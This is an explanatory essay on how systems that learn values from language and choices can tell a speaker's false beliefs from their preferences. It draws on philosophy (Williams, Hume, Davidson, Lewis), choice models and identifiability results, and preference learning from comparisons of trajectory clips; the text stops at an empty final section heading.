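# Telling a speaker's false beliefs from their preferences when learning values from language

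## Requests that rest on a mistake

People express their wants largely by asking for things. What a person asks for depends on what they believe as well as what they want, so anyone inferring a speaker's preferences from their words must also form a view of the speaker's beliefs. Philosophers of action have long discussed this connection, mainly to decide when a person has a reason to do something. Engineers met it later, when they began to build systems that learn what people want from instructions, choices and corrections. They build such systems because writing down a person's goals by hand is notoriously difficult, as Marklund and Van Roy (2024) observe in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. If the speaker is wrong about a relevant fact, such a system can carry out a request exactly and still leave the speaker with something they never wanted.

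### Gin, tonic and petrol

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an example in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), which Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, counts among the most influential papers in ethics. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams asked whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. In the original, the man pours for himself. If he instead pointed to the bottle and asked a barman for a measure of that with tonic, the example would become a problem about interpreting a speaker.

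The man asks for liquid from that bottle because he believes it holds gin. His wish for the liquid is an instrumental preference, meaning that he wants it only because he believes it leads to an outcome he prefers. His outcome preference is for a gin and tonic. An outcome preference is what a person wants to be the case, ranked independently of their beliefs about how to get it. A misinformed request is a sincere request that rests on a false belief and would not bring about what the speaker wants. If the bottle did hold gin and the man were wrong only about which town it came from, his request would rest partly on a false belief but would not be misinformed, because it would still get him his drink.

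Williams noticed that "his desire" can refer to two different things when a man mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle only because of his mistake. His desire to drink gin does not depend on the mistake, though he is wrong that this bottle would satisfy it. David Hume had drawn a similar line in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, where he allowed that a passion could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false supposition about what exists or if the person chose means that would not reach the end. He also supplied a test, which is to correct the mistake and see whether the desire remains. A person may long for a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". Likewise, if the man learned that the bottle held petrol, he would no longer want to drink from it, but he would still want gin.

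The test does not always give a clear answer. A person can want something both for its own sake and as a means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out. Someone who asks for honey to cure a cough may also like honey, so correcting her belief about the cough removes only part of the wish. The answer also depends on how many times one asks why. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a chess player tries to capture the opponent's queen only because he believes that this leads to winning. Similarly, the man in the bar may want gin only to relax. Anyone modeling a speaker therefore has to choose a list of outcomes and treat preferences among them as basic. A list of drinks is enough for a barman, but probably not for a doctor.

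### An odd preference or a false belief

Suppose the barman knows that the bottle contains petrol, and a man he has never met sincerely asks for a drink from it with tonic. The man may want to drink petrol, or he may want gin and have mistaken the bottle. Every misinformed request leaves the listener to work out whether the speaker has an odd preference or an ordinary preference combined with a false belief.

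The barman cannot tell by logic alone whether the man wants petrol or is mistaken about what is in the bottle. Hume held that someone who prefers the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger makes no error of reason. If he was right, the barman cannot dismiss a taste for petrol as incoherent. He cannot tell from the man's behaviour either, because a man who knew about the petrol and wanted it would point to the same bottle. Williams argued that an explanation of what someone does has the same form whether the beliefs in it are true or false, and that the man who drinks the petrol acts rationally relative to his false belief. There is also a formal proof that behaviour by itself does not determine both belief and preference.

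The barman will nonetheless conclude that the man has made a mistake, and he will almost certainly be right, because hardly anyone wants to drink petrol and plenty of people misidentify bottles. He is judging which explanation is more probable, which looks easy in Williams's case because one of them is so unlikely. A traveller who asks for the slower of two trains is harder to interpret, since she may plausibly like the scenery or have misread the timetable.

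*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who sees an error message about a missing module, concludes that a package is not installed, and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it doesn't fix the error. The paper's notation distinguishes what the user observed, what the user believed, what the user asked for and what was true. The user's outcome preference is fairly clear, since people reinstall packages to get a program working, but the agent can identify it only by considering more than the request itself.

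The question takes this form only for sincere speakers. A liar knows the facts and asks for something to mislead the hearer. Someone who asks ironically for a second bowl of a terrible soup does not want it and expects the hearer to see that. A vague request, such as one for "something cold", leaves several outcomes open but involves no factual mistake. A person who makes a reasoning error draws a wrong conclusion from true beliefs, whereas Williams's man reasons well from a false premise. Someone who gives in to temptation need not be mistaken about anything, like the smoker mentioned in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

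Once the barman suspects a mistake, he still has to decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Justification vs. Explanation* uses water instead of gin in its version of the story. It distinguishes a person's subjective reasons, which apply to the situation as they understand it, from their objective reasons, which apply to the situation as it is. The man has a subjective reason to ask for the bottle. Some philosophers tie all reasons to what a person would want without relevant false beliefs, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Internal vs. External* (2008) attributes to Michael Smith and Richard Joyce. Whether these corrected desires should take priority over what the person actually said is open to dispute.

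### The inference in symbols

A learner, here, is any system that infers preferences from what people say or do. The barman's reasoning carries over to it through Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* about the speaker after the speaker has made a request *u*:

$$P(h \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(u \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The prior, *P(h)*, is how probable the hypothesis was before the speaker said anything. The likelihood, *P(u | h)*, is how probable this request would be from a speaker of that kind. The denominator adds up the product of prior and likelihood over every hypothesis under consideration, so that the resulting probabilities sum to one. In the bar, a man who wants petrol and recognises it would very probably ask for that bottle, and so would a man who wants gin and mistakes the petrol for gin. The likelihoods are about equal, so which hypothesis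 is more probable after the request depends almost entirely on the priors.

The designer chooses what *h* includes. Evans and colleagues include the person's preferences and beliefs, how noisy their choices are, and how prone they are to temptation. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) includes only preferences.

To calculate with preferences, a learner needs them as numbers. A reward function *r* assigns a number to each outcome *x* in a set *X*:

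$$r : X \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad r(x) > r(y) \text{ when the person prefers } x \text{ to } y$$

The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. Here the function only describes how good each outcome is for the person, who doesn't have to be paid anything. It has to capture how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order, because people choose under uncertainty, and a small chance of something dreadful can outweigh a good chance of something pleasant. Jeon and colleagues define reward over whole paths that a robot might take, and Marklund and Van Roy define it over pairs of a state and an action, but the idea is the same.

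The likelihood still needs a model of how a speaker with given preferences and beliefs picks a request. The usual one is the softmax choice rule, under which an option's probability rises exponentially with its expected value:

$$P(u \mid r, b) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, V_b(u)\big)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\big(\beta\, V_b(u')\big)}, \qquad V_b(u) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(x_{u,s})$$

Here *b(s)* is the probability that the speaker gives to the world being in state *s*, and *x* with the subscripts *u* and *s* is the outcome of granting request *u* in that state. So *V* is the request's value to the speaker, given what the speaker believes, and it measures the strength of the instrumental preference. This fits the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the strength of an instrumental desire grows with the strength of the desire behind it and with the apparent usefulness of the means.

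The parameter *β* controls the noise. When *β* is zero, the speaker picks requests at random, and as *β* grows, the speaker gets closer to always picking the best one. Each extra unit of expected value multiplies the odds of a request by *e* to the power *β*, which is about 2.7 when *β* is 1 and about 20 when *β* is 3.

AI researchers often call the softmax rule Boltzmann rationality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also lists the names multinomial logit model, Gibbs measure and, for choices between two options, Bradley–Terry model. Jeon and colleagues justify the rule by showing that it follows if we assume only that a person settles for choices that are, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower *β*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the rule for obeying the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under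 which adding a third option never changes the odds between the first two, and urges researchers to look for other models of noisy choice.

Noise is also a poor model of false belief. A low *β* can account for a single strange request, but a man who mistakes the petrol for gin will keep asking for it as long as he believes it is gin. Evans and colleagues criticise models that treat every departure from optimal choice as random error, because persistent false beliefs cause the same errors repeatedly.

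### The accurate-belief assumption

The softmax rule needs a value for *b*, and the speaker's beliefs are no more visible than their preferences. The easiest course is to fill in the learner's own beliefs, written here with a subscript *L*:

$$b(s) = b_L(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Under the accurate-belief assumption, the learner assumes that the speaker's beliefs match the facts, or match the learner's own beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a person who wants a robot to reach treasure quickly in a small grid. The person believes that a robot leaving on the left edge reappears on the right. The robot knows that it does not, and "assumes the human knows that as well".

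The two forms of the assumption lead to the same conclusion when the learner has its facts right, but they can lead to different ones when the learner is mistaken. Suppose the bottle holds gin and the barman wrongly thinks it is petrol. If he assumes that his customer's beliefs match his own, he will conclude that the customer wants to drink petrol. If he assumes only that the customer's beliefs match the facts, he can consider whether he is wrong about the bottle.

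Designers can make this assumption through the form of an equation without stating it. Jeon and colleagues treat an utterance as a choice from the things a person could have said. Since a sentence has no reward of its own, they add a grounding function, which maps each sentence to the robot behaviours that fit it, and score the sentence by the reward of those behaviours. They use the same function for what the speaker expects the robot to do and for how the robot interprets the sentence. The formula therefore cannot represent a speaker who is mistaken about what their words will lead the robot to do, though they do not put it this way.

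One decent reason to build a learner like this is simplicity. If the speaker's beliefs are held fixed, each request is evidence only about her reward function. If she also makes no random errors, that evidence reduces to an inequality: what she asked for is worth at least as much to her as anything else she could have asked for. If her beliefs can vary, the learner has to pair every candidate reward function with every candidate belief. Jeon and colleagues describe the calculation as often intractable even over rewards alone.

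The other reason is that speakers usually know more than the learner about their own kitchens, their allergies, what they have already tried, and what their colleagues agreed last week. A learner that blamed every surprising request on ignorance would keep overruling people who were right. A well-informed speaker's request can also teach the learner about the world. If a regular who always drinks gin points to an unlabelled bottle, that is some evidence that the bottle holds gin.

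People also turn to an assistant because they do not know enough to act well alone, so Marklund and Van Roy call the assumption untenable in many applications. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Its methods assume that the person acts close to optimally, which is a bad description of someone still finding out how things work. Ruan and colleagues find that existing benchmarks for conversational agents often implicitly treat the user as a reliable source about the task.

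### Ana and the two boxes

The petrol example is vivid but hard to use for calculation, because a preference for petrol is so improbable. A plainer case has the same structure. Two identical closed boxes sit side by side, one holding coffee and the other tea. Ana looks inside and sees coffee on the left and tea on the right, then goes out. While she is away, someone may swap the boxes. When she returns, she asks a helper for "the left box" without opening either one. She is sincere, she knows left from right, and she cares only about which drink she gets. The helper does not yet know whether she prefers coffee or tea.

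| Element | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | *u* | "The left box"; she could have asked for the right one |
| State of the world | *s* | Coffee on the left, or, after a swap, tea on the left |
| Ana's belief | *b* | The probability she gives to each arrangement; she may or may not have heard of a swap |
| Outcome preference | *r* | Coffee over tea, or tea over coffee |
| Helper's belief | *b* with subscript *L* | The probability the helper gives to each arrangement; it may have watched the swap |

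If someone did swap the boxes, the left one now holds tea. Ana may want tea and have heard about the swap, or she may want coffee and not know about it. Wanting tea is ordinary, unlike wanting to drink petrol, so the helper has no odd preference from which to infer that she has made a mistake.

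## What requests and choices can reveal in principle

Suppose Ana faces the two boxes every day, with the same tastes and the same uncertainty about what is in them, and the helper records which box she asks for. Even with an endless record, the helper could not tell whether she prefers coffee or tea. A quantity is identifiable if a learner could in principle recover it from unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions. Neither Ana's preference nor her belief is identifiable from her requests alone.

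### One pattern of requests, several explanations

Let *p* be the probability that Ana gives to the coffee being on the left. Let *d* be the value she puts on coffee minus the value she puts on tea, so that *d* is negative if she prefers tea. She expects the left box to give her coffee with probability *p* and tea with probability 1 − *p*, and the right box to do the reverse. Writing *c* for coffee and *t* for tea, her expected gain from asking for the left box instead of the right is

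$$V(\text{left}) - V(\text{right}) = \big[p\,r(c) + (1-p)\,r(t)\big] - \big[(1-p)\,r(c) + p\,r(t)\big] = (2p-1)\,d$$

The softmax choice rule, with the noise parameter *β* set to 1, converts this gain into the probability of the request:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2p-1)d}}$$

Belief and preference affect the request only through their product. If Ana is 90% sure that the coffee is on the left and values it above tea by 1, the gain is 0.8. The gain is also 0.8 if she is 70% sure and values coffee above tea by 2, or if she thinks there is a 10% chance that the coffee is on the left and prefers tea by 1. In each case she asks for the left box 69% of the time. Infinitely many other pairs give the same figure. For any pair, replacing *p* with 1 − *p* and *d* with −*d* reverses her preference but leaves the figure unchanged.

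Suppose Ana lifts the lid and sees coffee on the left, and the helper sees her do it. Her *p* becomes 1, the gain becomes *d*, and the three explanations predict different requests. If she instead watches someone swap the boxes, her *p* becomes 1 − *p* and the gain becomes −0.8 under all three explanations, so her request would not help tell them apart.

| Ana's belief and preference | Asks for the left box at first | After seeing coffee on the left | After watching a swap instead |
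|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.9, *d* = 1 | 69% | 73% | 31% |
| *p* = 0.7, *d* = 2 | 69% | 88% | 31% |
| *p* = 0.1, *d* = −1 | 69% | 27% | 31% |

Watching the swap changes Ana's behaviour a great deal, yet the helper learns nothing from the change about which drink she likes.

### The general result

The same difficulty arises with any number of options and with decisions made over time. Economists study such decisions with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly picks from a short list of actions and each action affects the situation they face next. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares these models with the ones AI researchers use to infer rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the most common versions of the two are the same model. Economists attribute the noise in people's choices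 to passing tastes that the observer cannot see, while AI researchers attribute it to a built-in preference for varied behaviour. Both predict the same choices, so any limit on what one field can infer from them also applies to the other.

In these models a person's policy, written *π*, gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. It depends on the reward function *r*, on the person's beliefs *T* about which state will follow each action, and on a discount factor *γ*, which measures how much the person cares about later rewards compared with immediate ones:

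$$\pi = f(\gamma, r, T)$$

A learner observes *π* and wants to infer *γ*, *r* and *T* from it. Rawat and Rust explain that this is impossible without further restrictions, because many combinations of the three produce the same policy. They credit the result to several earlier papers, including Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

Counting the unknowns helps explain why. With ten states and three actions, a policy consists of 20 independent numbers, two for each state. It depends on 30 rewards, 270 independent transition probabilities and a discount factor, which makes 301 unknowns.

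There is also a short proof. The softmax rule in these models rests on two equations, where *Q* is the total value that the person expects from an action and *V* is the value of being in a state:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

The policy is then *e* to the power *Q* − *V*. Suppose that a person's reward for each action is the logarithm of how often they choose it, *r* = log *π*. If *V* is zero in every state, then *Q* equals log *π*, and *V* is the logarithm of the sum of the choice probabilities, which is log 1 = 0. The equations are therefore consistent, and this reward reproduces any observed policy exactly. It does so for every *γ* and every *T*, because both multiply a term that is zero. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any belief unless the learner already knows something about the rewards.

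Rawat and Rust use this reward as an example of one that fits perfectly but differs from the person's real reward. In Ana's case it would be about −0.37 for asking for the left box and −1.17 for asking for the right, as if she liked the left box for its own sake. An instrumental preference would replace her outcome preference. This reward would predict her requests correctly every day until she looked inside.

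Knowing a person's beliefs does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose *γ* and *T* are known. A learner can still pick any function *h* of the state, replace *r(s,a)* with

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

and get the same policy. These rewards agree about current behaviour and can disagree about what the person would do if actions began to have different consequences. To choose among them, economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. In a study of people reading serial fiction, for example, the researchers set the reward for giving up the story to zero. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong value distorts the other rewards without making the model fit any worse.

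A learner may not need to recover everything, though. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same under every reward that fits. Similarly, the helper only has to find out whether *d* is positive or negative. It does not have to distinguish the Ana who is 90% sure from the Ana who is 70% sure, since both want coffee.

### Assuming the reward or assuming the beliefs

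When a person's aim is obvious, a learner can treat the reward as known and infer the person's beliefs from their choices. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) does this with elite players, assuming they are trying to win. In tennis, one player serves throughout a game, which ends when someone has at least four points and a lead of two. The server can aim to the opponent's left, right or body. The paper sets the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The remaining unknowns are the server's beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the point if it does.

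Anderson and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the results of recorded serves, then estimated them again while requiring the players' choices of direction to be close to optimal. The two sets of estimates differed, and the researchers took the second to represent what the servers believed. They used the first to calculate better strategies. By their estimate, Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92% if Djokovic did not adapt. They concluded that servers choose badly mainly because they misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths, not because they cannot work out a good plan.

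This method still needs an assumption about how far ahead people plan. If Nadal planned his serves over the whole game, his choices against Roger Federer would imply beliefs that gave him only a 64% chance of winning each service game. He actually won 79% of them. If he thought only about the current point, the implied figure would be 81%. The same serves therefore suggest that Nadal was either pessimistic or fairly realistic, depending on how far ahead he is assumed to have planned. Rawat and Rust add that the inference relies on restricting the form that the servers' beliefs can take.

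Another study of tennis players attributes their departures from the best strategy to taste. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses data from the same volunteer project to examine how much risk servers take. A risky serve wins more points outright but misses more often, and most players serve more cautiously than they should if they care only about winning. Dupuy assumes that the players choose perfectly given their true odds, and that they may enjoy winning a point through a rally more than winning it with a single shot. A player in his model maximizes

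$$P(\text{win the point}) + w \cdot P(\text{win the point in a rally})$$

where *w* is the extra value of a rally. The estimated *w* is positive for 119 of 151 players, and for 76 of them the difference from zero is statistically significant. He calculates that this taste costs about $33,000 in expected prize money at a Grand Slam tournament.

The two studies could both be right, because one concerns choices of direction and the other choices of risk. But players would also serve too cautiously if they overestimated how often a risky serve misses. Dupuy supports his reading with evidence from outside the matches, including players' remarks about enjoyment and the share of training time that top players spend on rallies, about 90%. The remarks are some help, but the training time is weaker evidence, because players who overrated the importance of rallies would practise them just as much.

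Dupuy's approach relies on the form of the accurate-belief assumption that economists call rational expectations. This assumption is convenient because a researcher can estimate the actual probabilities by observing outcomes. Under it, if the coffee is on the left, the learner sets *p* to 1 and infers from Ana's requests that she prefers coffee by 0.8. If someone has secretly swapped the boxes, the learner sets *p* to 0 and infers from the same requests that she prefers tea by 0.8. The learner therefore cannot tell from the requests whether it has set *p* wrongly.

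### Measuring beliefs or changing them

The economist Charles Manski objected to this habit of assuming beliefs. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), he notes that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly deal with this by assuming particular expectations. He argues that asking people for their subjective probabilities would be better. By preferences he means what this report calls outcome preferences. Economists were long reluctant to collect such answers, but since about 1990 they have gathered a good deal of data on people's expectations about matters such as inflation and their own survival.

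Ana could tell the helper how likely she thinks it is that the coffee is on the left. If she says 70%, and her requests imply a gain of 0.8, then *d* must be 2. When she is unsure, the estimate is very sensitive to her answer, because *d* equals 0.8 divided by 2*p* − 1. An answer of 60% would make *d* 4, and 55% would make it 8, so a small rounding error could make a mild preference look strong. The direction of her preference is much more reliable, because any answer above 50% means that she wants coffee.

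A bet can measure the same belief without relying on her report. The philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out a systematic way to do this in *Truth and Probability* (1926). The helper might let Ana choose between winning a pound if the coffee is on the left and winning a pound if it is on the right. If she takes the first bet, she thinks the left is more likely, whichever drink she prefers. This assumes that she values a pound equally in both cases. The bet works where her original requests failed because it ties each arrangement of the boxes to a prize whose value to her is known. Choices can therefore separate belief from preference if the options vary enough, but everyday requests rarely come with such varied options.

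The remaining approach is to observe the person before and after a known change in information, as when Ana lifted the lid. Let *β* be unknown again. Before she looks, the log-odds that she asks for the left box are *β*(2*p* − 1)*d*, and afterwards they are *βd*. Dividing the first by the second leaves 2*p* − 1. If the two values are 0.8 and 2, the ratio is 0.4 and her original *p* was 0.7. The helper can recover her earlier belief and the direction of her preference without knowing how noisy her choices are, provided the noise is the same both times. The helper cannot recover the strength of her preference, because *d* appears only multiplied by *β*.

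Rawat and Rust describe a related result by Cao and colleagues (2021), who proved that a learner can identify a person's rewards up to a constant by seeing that person act in two environments that work differently enough. This change in the world helps the learner only if the person knows about it. If someone secretly swaps what is in the left box, Ana's requests stay the same. The helper must also be confident that Ana heard about the swap, believed it, and still wanted the same things afterward.

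### Belief, desire and meaning

Ana can also say "I believe the coffee is on the left", which seems to report the belief that her requests leave open. To use this report, the helper has to know what her words mean, and their meaning is a third unknown alongside her beliefs and desires.

This problem is central to the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of language. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he considered an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language. The interpreter may be able to tell that the speaker holds a sentence to be true, but this depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he gave an everyday example. Two friends watch a ketch sail by, and one of them calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend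 may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. Davidson thought the difference in usage more likely if the friend has good eyesight and a clear view.

Ana's statement may not reveal which drink she prefers if the listener is unsure what she means by "coffee." Suppose she prefers tea, thinks the tea is on the left, and calls tea "coffee." She would ask for the left box and say that she believes the coffee is there, exactly as a coffee drinker would. She would also say "I want coffee," so that statement doesn't reveal her preference either.

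Davidson's solution was to hold belief roughly fixed while working out meaning. The interpreter notes which sentences the speaker accepts in which circumstances, then assigns meanings that make the speaker right by the interpreter's own view of the facts, wherever that is plausible. If speakers of German accept "Es regnet" mostly when it is raining nearby, the interpreter takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson argued for it on the grounds that we can make sense of a speaker's mistakes only against a large background of beliefs that the speaker has right.

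Davidson later extended the method to desire in *Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action* (1980). There the interpreter starts from evidence about which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true, again without knowing what they mean. Davidson used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which people's preferences are among propositions, to argue that the interpreter could first identify some of the language's logical words from the pattern of these preferences. The interpreter could then work out how strongly the speaker believes and desires each sentence to be true, and assign meanings by looking at what in the world causes the beliefs. This idealized procedure requires a highly consistent speaker and far more evidence than any helper will have, and the interpreter still needs charity to connect the speaker's sentences to the world.

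Charity resembles the accurate-belief assumption, but it applies to a person's beliefs as a whole, so it allows for particular errors. Williams's man, for example, points at the petrol and calls it gin. An interpreter who insisted on making that one sentence true would conclude that "gin" is his word for petrol, whereas one who considered everything else he says about gin would conclude that he uses the word normally and is wrong about this bottle.

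David Lewis, in his own *Radical Interpretation* (1974), preferred a form of charity that allows more for mistakes. He asked how all the physical facts about a person he called Karl could determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He proposed that an interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that someone with his history of evidence and training ought to have, even if that evidence has misled him. Other principles require that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of his behaviour and that he generally tries to speak truthfully. Lewis did not prove that the principles leave only one interpretation. He wrote that if someone showed him two perfect solutions, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints.

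Lewis's version is more useful when the speaker may be misinformed. If a helper saw someone swap the boxes while Ana was out, and knows that she did not hear about it, it should expect her to believe that the coffee is still on the left, because her evidence supports that belief. An interpreter who tried to make this belief true would wrongly conclude that she thinks the coffee is on the right. To apply Lewis's version, the helper has to know what Ana has seen and heard, as well as what is in the boxes.

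Ana's statement, "I believe the coffee is on the left", can therefore break the tie under three conditions that are often reasonable. "Coffee" and "left" must have their usual meanings, Ana must know what she believes, and her statement must imply that *p* is above one half. A helper who has heard Ana call visible cups of coffee "coffee", or who knows that she speaks the same language as everyone around her, has good evidence for the first condition. If all three hold, the helper can rule out the pair with *p* = 0.1 and conclude that Ana wants coffee. The pairs with *p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.7 remain, so her statement does not show how much she wants it.

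She must also be sincere, or at least more likely to say this when she believes it than when she does not. If she is nine times as likely to say it when she believes it, hearing it multiplies the odds that she believes it by nine, but if she is equally likely to say it either way, the odds don't change. Ana has a good reason to be honest with a helper that is trying to get her the right drink. If she wanted tea but claimed to believe that the coffee was on the left, she could end up with coffee. This reason holds only if she cares more about her drink than about misleading the helper, so the helper needs some view of her preferences before it can rely on what she says about her beliefs.

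## Errors of learners that assume accurate beliefs

A helper that wrongly assumes Ana has heard about a swap will conclude that she likes the drink she was trying to avoid. A similar error can occur when people teach a system by judging its behaviour. In Marklund and Van Roy's treasure grid, a person compares short clips of a robot and says which she prefers. She wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so she prefers the clip in which the robot heads left. A learner that assumes she knows the layout may conclude that she wants something on the left.

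### Three ways to score a clip

A clip is a path of states and actions that lasts *T* steps and ends in the state $s_T$. To interpret a choice between two clips, the learner assumes that the person scores each clip and then chooses by the softmax rule, with the scores in place of expected values. The learner's inferences depend on which kind of score it assumes.

The simplest score is the partial return, which adds up the rewards during the clip:

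$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

The partial return model, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017, assumes that people prefer whichever clip contains more total reward. It ignores what happens after the clip ends. Under this model, a chess player who cared only about winning would be indifferent between any two clips that stopped before the end of the game, even if one side was about to lose its queen.

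Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed the cumulative advantage instead:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Delta_*(s_t, a_t), \qquad \Delta_*(s,a) = Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$$

Here $V_*(s)$ is the most reward anyone could collect from state *s* onward, and $Q_*(s,a)$ is the most they could collect if they first take action *a*. The advantage is therefore zero for the best action and negative for any other.

Marklund and Van Roy favour the bootstrapped return, which adds the person's own forecast *V* of the reward still to come:

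$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The forecast can be wrong, and the learner does not assume otherwise.

A corridor of five cells, with treasure in cell 5, is enough to compare the scores. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the treasure adds 10. If the robot tries to move left from cell 1, it hits a wall and stays where it is, but the person believes it will reappear in cell 5. The table gives the advantage of each move under her belief and under the truth.

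| Robot's cell | Left, as she believes | Right, as she believes | Left, in truth | Right, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If she chooses clips by cumulative advantage and the learner assumes that she knows about the wall, the learner has to find a reward function that would produce her advantages in a corridor with the wall. One such function sets the reward for each move equal to the advantage she gives it. A robot that maximized this reward would still reach the treasure from cells 3 and 4. From cells 1 and 2 it would go to the left wall and push against it forever, because the inferred reward doesn't penalize pushing. Every other reward function that fits her choices makes the same moves optimal, because the advantages determine which move is best, so the robot carries out the plan that would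 be best if she were right about the corridor.

With bootstrapped return, the learner can instead attribute the speaker's choice to her forecasts and keep the penalty for a step the same in both directions. From cell 2, she expects to collect 9 after a step left and 8 after a step right. Each step subtracts 1, so the clips score 8 and 7. To check this explanation, the learner can show her two clips that end in the same cell, such as one step from cell 2 to cell 3 and two steps from cell 1 to cell 3. The forecast for cell 3 then cancels out, and her choice depends only on the extra step.

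### Separating the goal from the forecast

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general if two axioms hold. The first is that some reward function captures how the person ranks endless futures, including gambles among them. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the endless future she imagines following it. Her beliefs about the future can be false, but she must apply the same beliefs to every clip, and they must imply that the robot's starting point stops mattering in the long run. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover someone who believes that one wrong step would ruin everything permanently.

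Their Alignment Theorem has two parts. First, under the axioms, some reward function and forecast together reproduce all her choices through bootstrapped return. Second, whenever a reward function and forecast do so, the reward function ranks endless futures as she does. In the proof, false beliefs about the future can greatly change the forecast, but they change the reward function only by subtracting the average reward per step that she expects. This amount is the same in every state, so subtracting it doesn't change any rankings.

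A person's choice between two clips can show what she prefers even when her beliefs are false, if the clips show what each action led to. This is consistent with the proof that behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs from rewards, because behaviour reveals only which action a person chose. Suppose the helper shows Ana two clips that each end with a hand on a closed box. Her choice depends on what she thinks is inside, so it is as ambiguous as her requests. If the clips continue until someone hands her a cup of coffee in one and a cup of tea in the other, her choice shows which drink she prefers.

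Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5×5 grid and stay there. One knew that the walls were solid. The other believed that the grid wrapped around, and so placed a high value on all the corners. Each compared random three-step paths. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, although their choices differed. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. A real person taking ten seconds per comparison would need more than 40 hours to provide that many, even for this small grid.

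The researchers had made the task harder by leaving out pairs of paths with the same end state. When they used only pairs that shared an end state, the forecasts cancelled out and learning was faster. This helped most when they multiplied the forecasts by up to eight, which otherwise slowed learning considerably.

These simulated people chose by bootstrapped return, the same model that the learner used to interpret them, so the experiment shows only that the method works if people choose this way. If they choose by partial return, the learner still succeeds, because it can set every forecast to zero. But if they choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, it fails along with the other two learners. In the corridor, such a person penalizes the robot for stepping right from cell 2. Her choices are identical to those of someone who dislikes that step for its own sake and expects nothing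 afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that people look beyond the end of a clip. When Christiano and colleagues fitted the partial return model to people's choices, the learned rewards included rewards that people were anticipating. This counts against partial return but does not distinguish between the other two scores, since both look ahead. A learner that ignores forecasts can make mistakes even when the forecasts are accurate. Suppose one action earns 0 and leads to a state with a forecast of 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads to a state with a forecast of −1. Including the forecasts, the clips score 1 and −0.5, so people usually choose the first. If such pairs are common enough in the data, a learner that uses partial return will rank the worse action higher.

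The damage from a false belief also depends on how much the belief changes what a person does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes simulated demonstrators who underestimate how often their moves will go astray, and a learner that assumes they act nearly optimally in the real environment. The error in the inferred reward grew with the gap between the demonstrators' behaviour and the behaviour the learner's model predicted, and was small when the gap was small. In one environment, the gap predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did. This is reassuring about slight misjudgements, but it is little help with Ana, whose mistake about a single fact reverses her request.

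### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

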